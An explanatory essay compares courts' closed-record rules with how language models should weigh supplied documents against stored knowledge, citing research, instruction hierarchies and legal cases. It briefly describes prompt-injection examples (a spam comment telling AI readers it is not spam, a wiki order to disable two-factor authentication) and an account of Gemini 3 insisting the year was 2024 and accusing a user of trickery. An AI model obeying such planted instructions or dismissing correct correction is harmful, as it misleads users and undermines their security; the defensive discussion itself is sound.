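# When an AI should set aside what it believes and reason only from given sources

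## Closed records in court and in language models

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People increasingly give language models documents to work from, such as a contract to summarise or a company's files to answer questions from. The model can then draw on both the documents and what it learned in training, and the two sometimes disagree. Courts have dealt with a similar problem for centuries. Jurors and judges know things that nobody has proved in the case before them, and court rules specify in some detail whether and how they may use that knowledge.

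Suppose a manufacturer asks a model to summarize a supply contract in which the price rises by 3% for goods shipped "after the United Kingdom's withdrawal from the European Union on 31 January 2021". The withdrawal took place on 31 January 2020, and almost any current model can state that date unaided. The summary should still give 2021, because its purpose is to report what the contract contains, and silently correcting the date would misrepresent the terms the parties signed.

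Advice on the same contract is another matter. A delivery in June 2020 came after the withdrawal but before the date in the clause, so the manufacturer's right to the extra 3% depends on whether the event or the date controls. An adviser who worked from either date alone would miss the dispute. And if the task is to check the contract for errors, the mismatch is exactly what the manufacturer wants to hear about. (Had the clause read "'Exit Day' means 31 January 2021", there would be much less to correct, since parties may define a term as they like.)

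Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested this dependence on the task. They found answers that a model gave consistently across rewordings of a question, prepared passages that contradicted those answers, and used the same contradiction in five tasks. In one, the model only has to copy out the sentence that answers the question. If the passage attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a witch's dance party, that is the correct answer. In another, the model answers in its own words, still from the passage alone. In a third, the model should ignore the passage and answer from memory. In the remaining two, the model should give both views, drawing either on its own knowledge and the passage or on two passages that disagree. Sun and colleagues point out that most earlier researchers had tested only question answering from a passage, and so assumed that the model should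 follow the passage.

### Where a model's answers come from

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the predictions. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, Anthropic's lesson for users of its Claude models, explains that the facts a model can recite are a side effect of learning to predict text. Stored knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and can state without seeing a document. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes it as solid on topics that many texts cover and thin on anything rare, recent or niche.

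It also stops at a date, the training cutoff, and the model learns nothing of later events until its developer trains it further or replaces it. Developers do this only occasionally. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons: retraining a large model is often impractical, and adding new material can damage what the model has already learned, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The delay varies a good deal between models on sale at the same time. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's specification page for a model released on 1 September 2026, lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. The same page lists a cutoff of February 2025 for a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge was therefore about a year and a half old that September.

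A model's knowledge can also decline well before its declared cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, then 0.93 on events up to December 2024, and 0.05 after that. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff, and the cutoff given in the model's own output was September 2021.

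A language model can give outdated information without indicating that it may be out of date. In one test, Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The European Union had set its limit at that level in February 2024. The model's answer relied on older, less strict American standards and showed no sign of doubt.

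It would help if models could report which facts they know. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. After they excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, GPT-5 picked the correct answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. But when the options also made the model label each answer as known or as a guess, it chose "known" for only 38% of the full set. Llama-3.3-70B erred in the other direction. Its accuracy fell to chance for periods after mid-2021, but it still labelled answers as known for periods up to early 2023. A rule that lets a model rely on its own knowledge whenever it is sure therefore depends on a self-assessment that can be too cautious or too confident.

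### What the prompt adds

Everything else reaches the model through the prompt, the text that the developer, the user and the surrounding software give it. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the space for this text, the context window, to a working memory. In the largest current Claude models it holds up to a million tokens (fragments of words), which Anthropic equates to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Besides the user's messages, it contains the developer's instructions, often notes from earlier conversations, and the supplied sources, such as documents, search results and the output of any tools the model has used. None of this text changes the model's parameters, so if the manufacturer opens a new session without the contract or any saved notes, the model will not have the clause and will give the withdrawal date as 2020.

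In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of files or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) presents RAG as a remedy for hallucination, in which a model fluently states things that are false. In many products, the model itself now triggers the search when a question seems to need one. Pęzik and colleagues warn that the model may fail to detect that a question depends on the date, or that the search may return only part of the relevant information.

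Retrieval gives a model more text but no rule for what to do when that text conflicts with its stored knowledge. The model computes each word from the prompt and its parameters together, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which of them a given fact came from. Specialists have trouble tracing the source afterwards. In the keynote lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) described a comparison of two methods for tracing a model's answer to its stored knowledge. One uses the training examples that influenced the answer most, and the other uses individual units inside the network. The two methods gave different explanations of the same answers.

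### Conflict, deference and override

A knowledge conflict occurs when a supplied source and the model's stored knowledge give different answers. The source can be a retrieved document, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) also counts the user's instructions and tool output. The term often also covers contradictions between passages and contradictions within what the model learned, which Sun and colleagues treat separately. If the contract mentioned the withdrawal but gave no date, there would be a gap rather than a conflict. Whether the model may fill a gap from stored knowledge is a separate question from whether it may contradict a source.

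When a source conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, deference means answering from the source, and override means answering from stored knowledge. Neither term implies a mistake. One passage in Sun and colleagues' data recommends drops of motor oil for toothache. A model that repeats this advice is deferring, which is right if the user asked what the passage recommends but wrong if the user wants to treat a toothache.

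In a widely reported exchange in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 failed to override what it had learned in training. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was trying out the model a day before its release. Its training data ran only through 2024 and it had no internet connection, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. According to the news site Storyboard18, it kept insisting on this when Karpathy tried to show it the real date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused him of trickery, and that it accepted the date once it had access to live information.

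Experiments can measure how often models follow a source or their own memory, and explicit instructions do not make them consistent. It is less clear how often the two conflict in practice. Augenstein notes that conflicts are rare in the documents that real searches return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. Augenstein also sorts facts into three kinds, which helps in guessing whether the source or the memory is right. Some facts never change, such as the date of the UK's withdrawal. Others change over time, such as an exposure limit, and for these a recent source is usually more accurate than an older memory. On disputed matters, the answer depends on the point of view. But a model should sometimes follow the source even when its memory is right. The manufacturer's model may confidently and correctly date the withdrawal to 2020, but its summary should still give the source's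 date of 2021.

### How a court builds its record

The Federal Judicial Center's *Federal Courts and What They Do*, a booklet for visitors to American courthouses, opens with a dispute over whether Bill Jones ran a red light before his car hit John Smith's. The court relies on the two sides and their lawyers to present evidence, rather than investigating the accident itself. The evidence consists of objects, documents and witness testimony. Each side also challenges the other's case. The judge rules on which evidence they may use and explains the law. The fact finder, which is the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge, then decides what happened. A court reporter takes down every word, and the transcript, papers and exhibits make up the record.

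Suppose a juror drives through that junction every day and remembers that the light was stuck on green that week, though no witness has mentioned it. The juror may well be right but is not allowed to use this memory. Judges who use the standard wording of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, tell jurors to decide "solely on the evidence received at the trial" and explain that anything they saw or heard while the court was not in session is not evidence.

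If the loser appeals, the higher court works under a tighter limit. According to the U.S. Courts website, appeals courts hear no witnesses and take no new evidence. They review whether the trial was fair and whether the judge applied the law correctly. The Second Circuit's *FRAP 10. The Record On Appeal* reproduces the federal rule listing what the record contains: the papers and exhibits from the trial court, the transcript, and a certified copy of the docket entries, which are the clerk's log of the case. The same rule lets the courts restore material omitted by accident so that the record shows what happened at trial, but neither side may use it to improve its case.

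The Federal Judicial Center illustrates the division of labour between trial and appeals courts with an example in which six people collecting signatures for a petition are convicted of demonstrating within 500 feet of an embassy. An appeals court would rarely disturb the jury's finding about the distance. But it might well decide that the trial judge misread the law and that collecting signatures does not count as demonstrating, in which case the six would go free.

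Lawyers at the firm Robins Kaplan describe appeals as review "on a closed record". The term can also mean any fixed set of sources that must be the only basis for a decision or an answer, such as the trial evidence for a jury or the contract for a model summarising it. With an open record, the model may also use its stored knowledge, as when it advises on the contract or checks it for errors.

Three sets of court rules bear on the model's problem. The first confines the fact finder to the trial record, regardless of what else that person knows. The second, judicial notice, is the main exception, and lets a court accept a fact without evidence because nobody could reasonably dispute it. The third, the rules of appellate review, determines how wrong a decision must be before a higher court reviewing the same record will change it. The main examples of all three come from American federal law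 because its rules are written down and easy to consult. Other systems differ, sometimes a great deal. In much of continental Europe, the judge takes a larger part in gathering evidence, and a first appeal can reopen the facts.

### Premises, beliefs and orders

These rules govern which statements a decision-maker may use as premises in a given task. The matching question for language models is when a supplied source should displace stored knowledge. Augenstein calls this question underexplored, and it is easy to confuse with two others.

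A decision-maker may believe something that it is not allowed to reason from. When a judge strikes out a witness's answer, the jurors have to reach a verdict without it, even if they are quite sure that it was true. Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for treating a statement as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it, and Cohen's *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (1991) applies the contrast to juries. The distinction is useful for language models because we can ask what a model should reason from without first settling whether it believes anything.

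Whose orders a model obeys is a separate question from which sources it takes facts from. Developers of AI systems publish rankings, called instruction hierarchies, of who may command a model. The developer typically comes first, then the user, with documents and tool output at the bottom. Under such a ranking, a model should ignore a line in a web page that orders it to forward the user's files, but the ranking doesn't cover what to do when the page contains a wrong date. A model can take its facts from a document whose commands it ignores, just as a jury can accept all of a witness's testimony without having to obey the witness. The two questions overlap when a person with authority over the model, such as a user who wants a summary, decides what it should reason from.

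A juror who sets something aside knows what it was, but a model may not. Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to assume that the date was the end of the month before each outcome, and to answer as it would have on that day. The share of answers that it labelled as already known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed, so it was still using the knowledge behind those answers.

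## Why courts confine decisions to the record, and which reasons apply to an AI

American courts require jurors to ignore what they know about a case from outside the trial, even a correct memory that a traffic light was stuck. Courts sometimes order a second trial to enforce this rule, although it seems likely to make more verdicts wrong. Their reasons mostly concern people other than the juror, such as the party who would want to respond to the juror's memory, and some of those people have no equivalent when someone asks a language model a question.

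### The rule and its enforcement

The leading statement of the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965). A Louisiana court had sentenced Wayne Turner to death for murder after a three-day trial. The two main prosecution witnesses were deputy sheriffs, who testified that Turner had led them to the cartridge clip of the murder weapon. The same two men also helped look after the jurors, whom state law kept apart from the public until the trial ended. Deputies drove the jurors to restaurants, ate with them and ran their errands.

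Both deputies denied discussing the case with any juror, and Louisiana's highest court upheld the conviction because Turner could show no harm. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, with one justice dissenting. It held that evidence against a defendant must come from the witness stand in a public courtroom, where the defendant can confront and cross-examine the witness with a lawyer's help. Turner's lawyer had cross-examined the deputies at length, but had no way to challenge the trust they might have earned from jurors over three days of meals and car rides.

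Judges are under a similar restriction. Rule 605 in the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars the presiding judge from testifying at the trial. To explain why, the committee that drafted it asked who would rule on objections to the judge's testimony, whether anyone could cross-examine the judge effectively, and whether the jury would take the testimony as an official endorsement of one side. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Rule 605 Commentary* reprints this explanation. According to *§ 18.07 Competency of Judge*, courts have applied the rule even where the judge never took the stand. In a 2005 case, a trial judge had told the jury that he was convinced a witness meant to defraud a bank. In another case, a judge's law clerk had visited the scene of a traffic accident.

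After a verdict, Rule 606(b) stops jurors from testifying about what they said to each other or what swayed their votes. It makes an exception for "extraneous prejudicial information" that reached the jury, so a court can overturn a verdict because of outside information, but usually not because the jury's discussion was muddled.

A juror's own memory can have the same effect. In 1924 the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals held that a conviction cannot stand if a juror influenced the verdict by telling the others important facts from personal knowledge. Simmons (2026), in *Juror’s surprise revelation triggers mistrial in murder case*, reports on a Mississippi trial that ended in July 2026 without a verdict. After nearly two hours of deliberation, the jury sent the judge a note asking whether it was a problem that one juror had lived at the apartments where the shooting took place and had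 heard the shots. The court had already sent the alternate juror home, and the judge declared a mistrial. The prosecutor said that nobody knew whether the juror had influenced the others. The four days of testimony will have to be repeated, starting in January.

### General experience and private knowledge

Courts accept that jurors know things about the world, so they have to separate that general knowledge from what a juror knows about the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Warger v. Shauers* (2014) drew this distinction in a dispute over a road accident. Gregory Warger lost a leg after a truck hit his motorcycle, and he sued the driver unsuccessfully. A juror then reported that the forewoman had told the others that her daughter had caused a fatal crash and that a lawsuit would have ruined the daughter's life.

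Warger asked for a new trial and did not get one. The court classed the story as "internal", part of the general experience jurors bring with them. "External" matters include publicity and information about the particular case, and the story of the daughter's crash contained no information about Warger's. But the court was only deciding which testimony can be used to attack a verdict, and it did not hold that the forewoman had behaved properly. It noted that an earlier decision had treated even jurors' drunkenness as internal.

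Jurors' professional expertise is harder to classify, and state courts have disagreed about it. In *People v. Maragh* (2000), New York's highest court ordered a new trial in a homicide case because nurses on the jury had given the other jurors their own estimates of the victim's blood loss. In *Kendrick v. Pippin* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a juror who was an engineer had not introduced extraneous information by calculating a driver's speed and reaction time. The court reasoned that the engineer had applied professional skill to the facts in evidence, and the nurses could have made much the same argument.

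The philosopher Carnap (1955) describes the same mixture in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*. When a juror thinks that witness A more probably lied than witness B, Carnap takes the juror to mean this relative to the trial evidence plus whatever general knowledge the juror has, for instance of psychology.

A language model needs some general knowledge to understand its sources, such as what a battery is when it reads a repair report. It may also have learned about a named company or a particular lawsuit, which in a juror would count as external knowledge. The difficult cases resemble the nurses' estimates. For example, a model may know that one make of phone often has bad batteries. That is general knowledge, but it could settle a dispute about a particular phone.

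### The case for using everything one knows

As Carnap argued in *Inductive Logic and Science*, a forecast of a one-in-five chance of rain is incomplete until the forecaster adds which observations it is based on. The completed statement can be correct even if the observations are false, because it is only about how strongly they support the forecast. So someone can work out what a document supports without believing the document.

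Carnap held that people should base their degrees of belief on all the relevant evidence they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* traces this "requirement of total evidence" to a book he published in 1950. A juror who followed it would count the memory of the stuck traffic light, even though it is outside the record.

The best-known argument for using all the available evidence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that an ideal reasoner never does worse, on average, by using free information before deciding. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, found another forerunner in a 1931 paper.

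*The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz, 2025) works through the proof using the example of a hiker who must decide today whether to pack an umbrella for tomorrow. Packing it is worth 3 units if it rains and −1 if it does not, and leaving it at home is worth 0 either way. With a 20% chance of rain, packing it has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so the hiker should leave it. The hiker could also look at a barometer before deciding. If it has fallen, the chance of rain is 95% and packing the umbrella is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.8. If it has not fallen, the chance is 15% and packing is worth −0.4, so the hiker should still leave the umbrella at home. For these chances to average 20%, the barometer must fall on one day in sixteen. A hiker who always looks therefore gains 2.8 ÷ 16 = 0.175 on average, compared with 0 for one who never does.

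The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Write *p* for the possible findings, *h* for the possible states of the world, *a* for the available acts, *P* for probability and *u* for value. Then

Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ P(h and p) u(a, h) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ P(h and p) u(a, h).

On the left, the reasoner picks the best act for each finding, while on the right the reasoner must pick one act for all of them. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. A government that may set a different tax regime in each state cannot do worse than one that must impose a single regime everywhere, because it can still choose the same regime for every state.

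The proof assumes that looking does not itself leave the reasoner worse off or affect what the reasoner is betting on. It also assumes that the reasoner revises probabilities correctly and can tell exactly what the observation was. Ahmed and Salow challenge the last assumption with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance places the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those three are even. So a glance at an odd position makes "even" look twice as likely as "odd", and a glance at an even position does the opposite. Someone who can bet on either one, paying 60 cents to get a dollar back if right, will buy the losing bet after every glance, and would do better not to look.

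Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* goes further and calls Good's conclusion "clearly false". Schurz replies that Schwarz's cases fall outside the theorem because they either attach a penalty to the information or involve someone who has predicted the reasoner's choice. Whichever of them is right, a language model is probably not an ideal reasoner. It has trouble telling which of its answers rest on knowledge and which are guesses, as GPT-5 did with the economic data, so it struggles to give each piece of stored knowledge the right weight.

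Schurz also considers information that improves decisions on average but is unfair to individuals. A factory hiring for heavy work could use the fact that men are on average stronger than women. Testing each applicant's strength works better, because sex then adds nothing to the prediction. Where no such test is available, Schurz concedes that using the average will select stronger workers overall but turn away some strong women. The same tradeoff arises when a court or an AI model judges people by what is generally true of their group.

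### Leaving out what one believes

Good's theorem is about someone deciding alone. It doesn't cover a second person who has to respond to the decision or build on it, and obligations to other people can be a reason to leave information out. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz analysed reasons of this kind in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when they decide on his schooling. High fees might keep Colin in a job he wants to leave, but because of the promise he leaves that out of the decision.

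Raz called this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It keeps those reasons from being weighed at all, instead of outweighing them, but only within its scope. Colin may still think about his job when he buys a car, and a juror who must leave the stuck traffic light out of the verdict can still call the city about it the next morning.

The juror will probably still believe that the light was stuck. Cohen, who wrote on juries in 1991, distinguishes belief from acceptance in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). He defines believing something as being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it as adopting a policy of using it as a premise. People usually cannot switch their beliefs on and off, but they can choose their premises. A judge can therefore reasonably ask jurors to reason only from the evidence, but not to stop believing what they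 remember. Experiments can test how well jurors keep to the evidence.

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (also 1992), added that what a person accepts can change with the task while their beliefs stay the same. Someone planning a building project may assume that costs will come in at the top of the builders' estimates, because running out of money would be a disaster, but name a lower figure if offered a bet on the final bill. Similarly, a model is not being inconsistent if it gives the UK's withdrawal date as 2021 when it summarises a contract and as 2020 when it advises on it. Raz, Cohen and Bratman explain how a reasoner can set a belief aside, but whether it should depends on what doing so achieves for the other people involved.

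### The courts' reasons in four kinds of work

Suppose a buyer on an online marketplace complains that a second-hand phone arrived with a defective battery. The seller submits a report from a repair shop that found nothing wrong with the battery. A model could summarise the report for the marketplace's staff, advise the buyer whether to press the claim, or adjudicate by deciding whether to grant the refund. It could also grade trainees' decisions in past disputes against a reference answer that the marketplace supplies. Suppose also that the model learned in training that phones of this make often have bad batteries.

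The Supreme Court's main concern in Turner's case was the defendant's chance to answer the evidence, and that concern applies in full when a model acts as an adjudicator. If the model orders the refund because of the make's reputation but never mentions it, the seller cannot reply that this phone came from a later batch with a better battery. A trainee has a similar complaint if their answer matches the key but they lose marks because the model remembers something different. The buyer who asks for advice faces no opponent in the conversation and would want to hear about the reputation. The model should say that it is relying on that reputation, so that the buyer can ask questions. In a summary, a remark about bad batteries that isn't marked as the model's own would be unfair to the seller, because the staff might take it for one of the repair shop's findings.

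Courts also distrust a juror's private knowledge because, unlike a witness's testimony, it isn't given under oath or tested by cross-examination. A model's stored knowledge is no better tested, and the model often cannot identify its source. But this argument assumes that the record is more reliable than memory, and a report from a repair shop that the seller chose and paid may not be. An AI adviser should therefore weigh the report against what it knows. An adjudicator has more reason to trust the file if both sides have seen and commented on it, and a grader has more reason to trust the answer key if someone competent has checked it. Reliability doesn't matter for a summary, which should give the shop's findings whether they are right or wrong.

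Rule 605 is meant to keep a judge from taking on a second role. People who divide up a decision rely on each other to stick to their own parts. If one person doesn't, the others can reach the wrong conclusion even if they make no mistakes themselves.

Suppose that the battery turns out to be defective in four out of five complaints about this make. Before anyone reads the repair shop's report, then, the odds in favour of the buyer's claim are 4:1. The shop would be six times as likely to write this report about a sound battery as about a defective one, so the report counts 6:1 against the claim. Multiplying 4:1 by 1:6 gives odds of 4:6, or a 40% chance that the battery was defective. This is the right answer on all the evidence, and it means the buyer should not get a refund.

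Now suppose that the model, asked to summarise the report, tells a member of staff that the report shows a 40% chance of a defect. The staff member also knows the make's reputation and, quite properly, takes it into account. Multiplying 4:6 by 4:1 gives 16:6, or about 73%, and the buyer gets the refund. Both of them calculated correctly, but the reputation went in twice. Had the model reported that the document counts six to one against the claim, the staff member would have arrived at 40%. (Starting from even odds, the report alone would bring the chance of a defect down to about 14%.)

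The mistake was to describe the 40% as what the report shows. Carnap observed that when a speaker gives a probability without naming the evidence, listeners should take it to rest on everything relevant that the speaker knows, so a bare "40%" would have been accurate. Combining a model's overall estimate with one's own can also be reasonable. If the staff member's 4:1 had come from separate evidence, such as tests on this particular phone, 73% would have been about right. But a model and its reader have often learned from the same public sources, and the reader cannot tell from a single figure how much of the model's evidence is new.

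Double counting is mainly a danger for summaries, because someone else will weigh them. When a grader relies on its own memory, the problem is instead that its marks no longer measure agreement with the key, and the marketplace cannot compare them with marks from a model whose memory differs. An adjudicator that brings in the make's reputation has in effect given evidence for the buyer. Only the adviser has good reason to do the whole calculation, because a buyer with no estimate of their own is best served by the 40% and a brief explanation of what went into it.

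Finally, a fixed record lets someone else check the decision. An appeals court could not check a verdict that rested on a juror's memory. A marketplace that audits refunds decided by a model needs such a record too, especially because developers replace their models, and the stored knowledge behind an old decision is lost with the old model. An auditor can check a mark using only the trainee's answer and the key, or a summary using only the repair shop's report. Advice to a buyer rarely gets this kind of review. A law firm that has to answer for its advice might want one, but a list of the facts the model relied on would be enough, so the model would not have to ignore anything.

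### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts can confine decisions to the record partly because two opposing sides have tried to fill it. If the make's reputation helps the buyer, the buyer's lawyer has a strong incentive to call an expert on batteries. Someone who pastes an old leaflet about medicine doses into a chat window has no opponent to produce the current one. If the recommended dose has changed and the AI leaves this out because it is not in the leaflet, probably no one else will bring it up. A trial judge also decides what can enter the record, whereas retrieval software may add a passage simply because its wording resembles the question.

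Most answers from a model cannot be appealed. One person reads them and acts on them, so there is little need for a fixed basis for review, and little chance that a reviewer will catch an error. Trials also serve a different purpose. A trial is meant to find out what happened, but it also has to settle a dispute in a way that gives both sides a hearing, and courts accept some loss of information to do that. A person who asks whether two medicines are safe together wants the truth. There must be some other reason to confine the answer to a leaflet, and the obvious one is that the person asked what the leaflet contains.

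Courts can also deal with private knowledge by choosing someone who does not have it, an option that hardly exists for models. In the Mississippi case, lawyers for both sides had asked during jury selection whether anyone knew the facts. If the juror had spoken up, someone else could have taken the seat. A marketplace cannot easily find a capable model that has never read about phones. It has to rely on the model to keep that knowledge out of its decision, and the Mississippi judge chose not to rely on the juror to do that.

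The juror who heard the shots could still testify at the new trial, before a different jury, and both sides could question him. Similarly, a model that remembers the bad batteries can look for published reports on the make if the marketplace gives it a search tool, add them to the file, and let the seller answer them before it decides.

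## Deciding whether a task is confined to its sources, and who may confine it

People who give a language model a document rarely say whether the model should rely only on that document, whereas a judge tells jurors to rely only on the evidence in the record. Someone who uploads a home insurance booklet and asks "Am I covered if a pipe bursts?" may want to know what the booklet says or what would happen if they made a claim, and may not realize that these are different questions.

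A model can settle most cases by considering four points in order. First, an explicit instruction to keep to the sources, or to go beyond them, takes priority over anything the model might infer. Second, the model has to check that whoever gave the instruction was entitled to. Third, if nobody has given an instruction, the model can usually tell what the person wants from the kind of task. Fourth, a few limits apply regardless of the instruction or task, mainly where someone is in danger or where an answer drawn only from the sources would deceive the reader.

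The order matters because the usual meaning of a task can be misleading. A summary normally keeps to the document, so a model that started from the word "summarise" would miss the second part of a manager's request to "summarise this and correct anything out of date".

### Who may close the record

One of the more detailed instruction hierarchies is in the Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) describes how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, every instruction has a level of authority:

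| Level | Where the instructions come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec itself | Nobody, within a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age | OpenAI |
| Developer | The business that builds an application on the model | OpenAI; the developer can also replace the Spec's defaults at this level |
| User | The person using the application | The developer and OpenAI; users can also replace the Spec's defaults at this level |
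| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Anyone above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool outputs, attached files, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages | Not applicable |

Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, whereas an implicit one can override a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the request doesn't mention swearing.

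To decide which instructions apply, the model collects the candidates and gives each one the level of the message or section that contains it. It then drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, are replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes. An instruction can conflict with the purpose of a higher one as well as with its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has set up a model to give recipes and cooking advice, and the model declines to report the sports news even though nobody has forbidden it.

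Suppose an insurer builds an assistant for its customers and tells it to answer only from the policy booklet. If a customer asks it to forget the booklet and say what insurers usually cover, the assistant should still use only the booklet, because the developer set that restriction. If the same customer had uploaded the booklet to a general chatbot and written "use only this", they could lift their own restriction in a later message. A follow-up such as "and what about floods?" would probably leave the restriction in place, since the model should assume that earlier context still matters when it cannot tell whether the user has changed the subject.

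OpenAI justifies the developer's wide powers by trusting that developers who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. That argument is reasonable for recipe apps but weaker for a customer with a flooded kitchen, who cannot easily change insurers in the middle of a claim. In court, neither side decides alone what goes into the record, but the insurer chooses the sources and has an interest in the answer. The ranking determines whose instruction the model follows, but it does not make the resulting record fair to the customer. An insurer that wanted the assistant to decide claims, and not just explain the booklet, would therefore need some other way for customers to add evidence.

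OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the root and system levels had equal authority until September 2025, when the company separated them to show which rules nobody can override. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the version of 29 October 2026, which groups the guidance under five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that this version updates the chain of command and has a subsection called "consider context carefully", on using conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

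### Documents can supply facts but not orders

Files and search results rank lowest to protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the model in a web page or document. OpenAI therefore tells its models to treat any instruction in quoted text, an attachment or a tool output as information about what the text contains.

The ranking covers only commands, so "no authority" does not mean "not credible". Because the ranking leaves out the model's stored knowledge, it does not imply that the model should trust its memory of insurance policies over the booklet in front of it.

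OpenAI gives an example of a spam filter in which authority and credibility both matter. A developer asks the model whether a comment on a dog-care business's post is spam. The comment promotes a cryptocurrency and tells any language model reading it that it is "extremely relevant and definitely not spam". The correct answer is that it is spam. But the added words are a claim, not an order, so the rule against obeying quoted text does not fully explain why the model should disregard them. The model also has to take into account that a spammer would obviously make this claim and that the rest of the comment contradicts it.

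A document's claim to be complete needs similar treatment. Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, stating that the written terms are the whole bargain between the parties. If the insurance booklet has one, a model advising the customer should take it into account, because it may prevent the customer from relying on something a salesperson promised. The model can still consider insurance law or anything else outside the booklet, because the clause describes the deal between the insurer and the customer and isn't an instruction to the model.

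Someone with authority can, however, delegate some of it to a document. Suppose a teacher tells a model to mark essays using an attached marking scheme, and the scheme says to accept only the answers it lists. The teacher has in effect confined the model to those answers, and the model should comply. The same instruction would have no authority if it appeared in a student's essay. Delegation can also be partial. In OpenAI's example, a developer permits a shop's customer service model to follow a customer's preferences on style only. The model should thank the customer in the words they asked for, but should not follow a second preference telling it to grant any shipping discount they want.

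Users can also delegate authority implicitly. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, the assistant should normally follow the project's README file, even if the user has not mentioned it. OpenAI asks the model to decide how far to trust a file by how much the user probably knows about it and controls it. The model should trust an instruction file in the project folder more than a stray text file among the downloads, and should not trust a random web page at all. If an instruction might be intended but could do serious damage, the model should ask. In one example, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an order to turn off two-factor authentication. The user did delegate authority to the page, but the model should still check before acting on that order.

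Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. It calls documents, search results and tool outputs "conversational inputs", and tells Claude to treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them, but should not simply carry them out. The constitution addresses separately whether Claude should believe such inputs. Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of a low-quality website. Claude doesn't have to follow instructions from either source, so this advice is only about their reliability.

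Developers have to train models to respect these rankings. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace, described an early method. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, the researchers trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. Ignoring a malicious instruction is sensible, but ignoring the facts in the same document would be a mistake, because the model may need them for its answer. Training also does not guarantee compliance. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document.

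### What the task implies

When nobody has given an instruction about sources, an AI can ask whether the answer is meant to describe the source or the world. Adding outside facts, even true ones, makes a description of the source less accurate, but leaving out a relevant fact can make an answer about the world wrong.

| Task | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Closed | The reader wants to know what the document contains, including its errors |
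| Extraction | Closed | A figure supplied from memory would look as though it came from the document |
| Translation or reformatting | Closed | The reader needs the same content in another form |
| Grading to a key | Closed | The mark should measure agreement with the key |
| Counterfactual exercise | Closed on the assumed facts | The person has asked what would follow if they were true |
| Advice | Open | The person will act on the answer |
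| Fact-checking | Open | A text cannot confirm its own accuracy |
| Research | Open | The sources supplied are a starting point |
| Question about an uploaded file | Depends on the question | The person may want either kind of answer |

These defaults apply to facts about the subject, not to the general knowledge a model needs to understand its sources, such as knowledge of German for translating a German letter.

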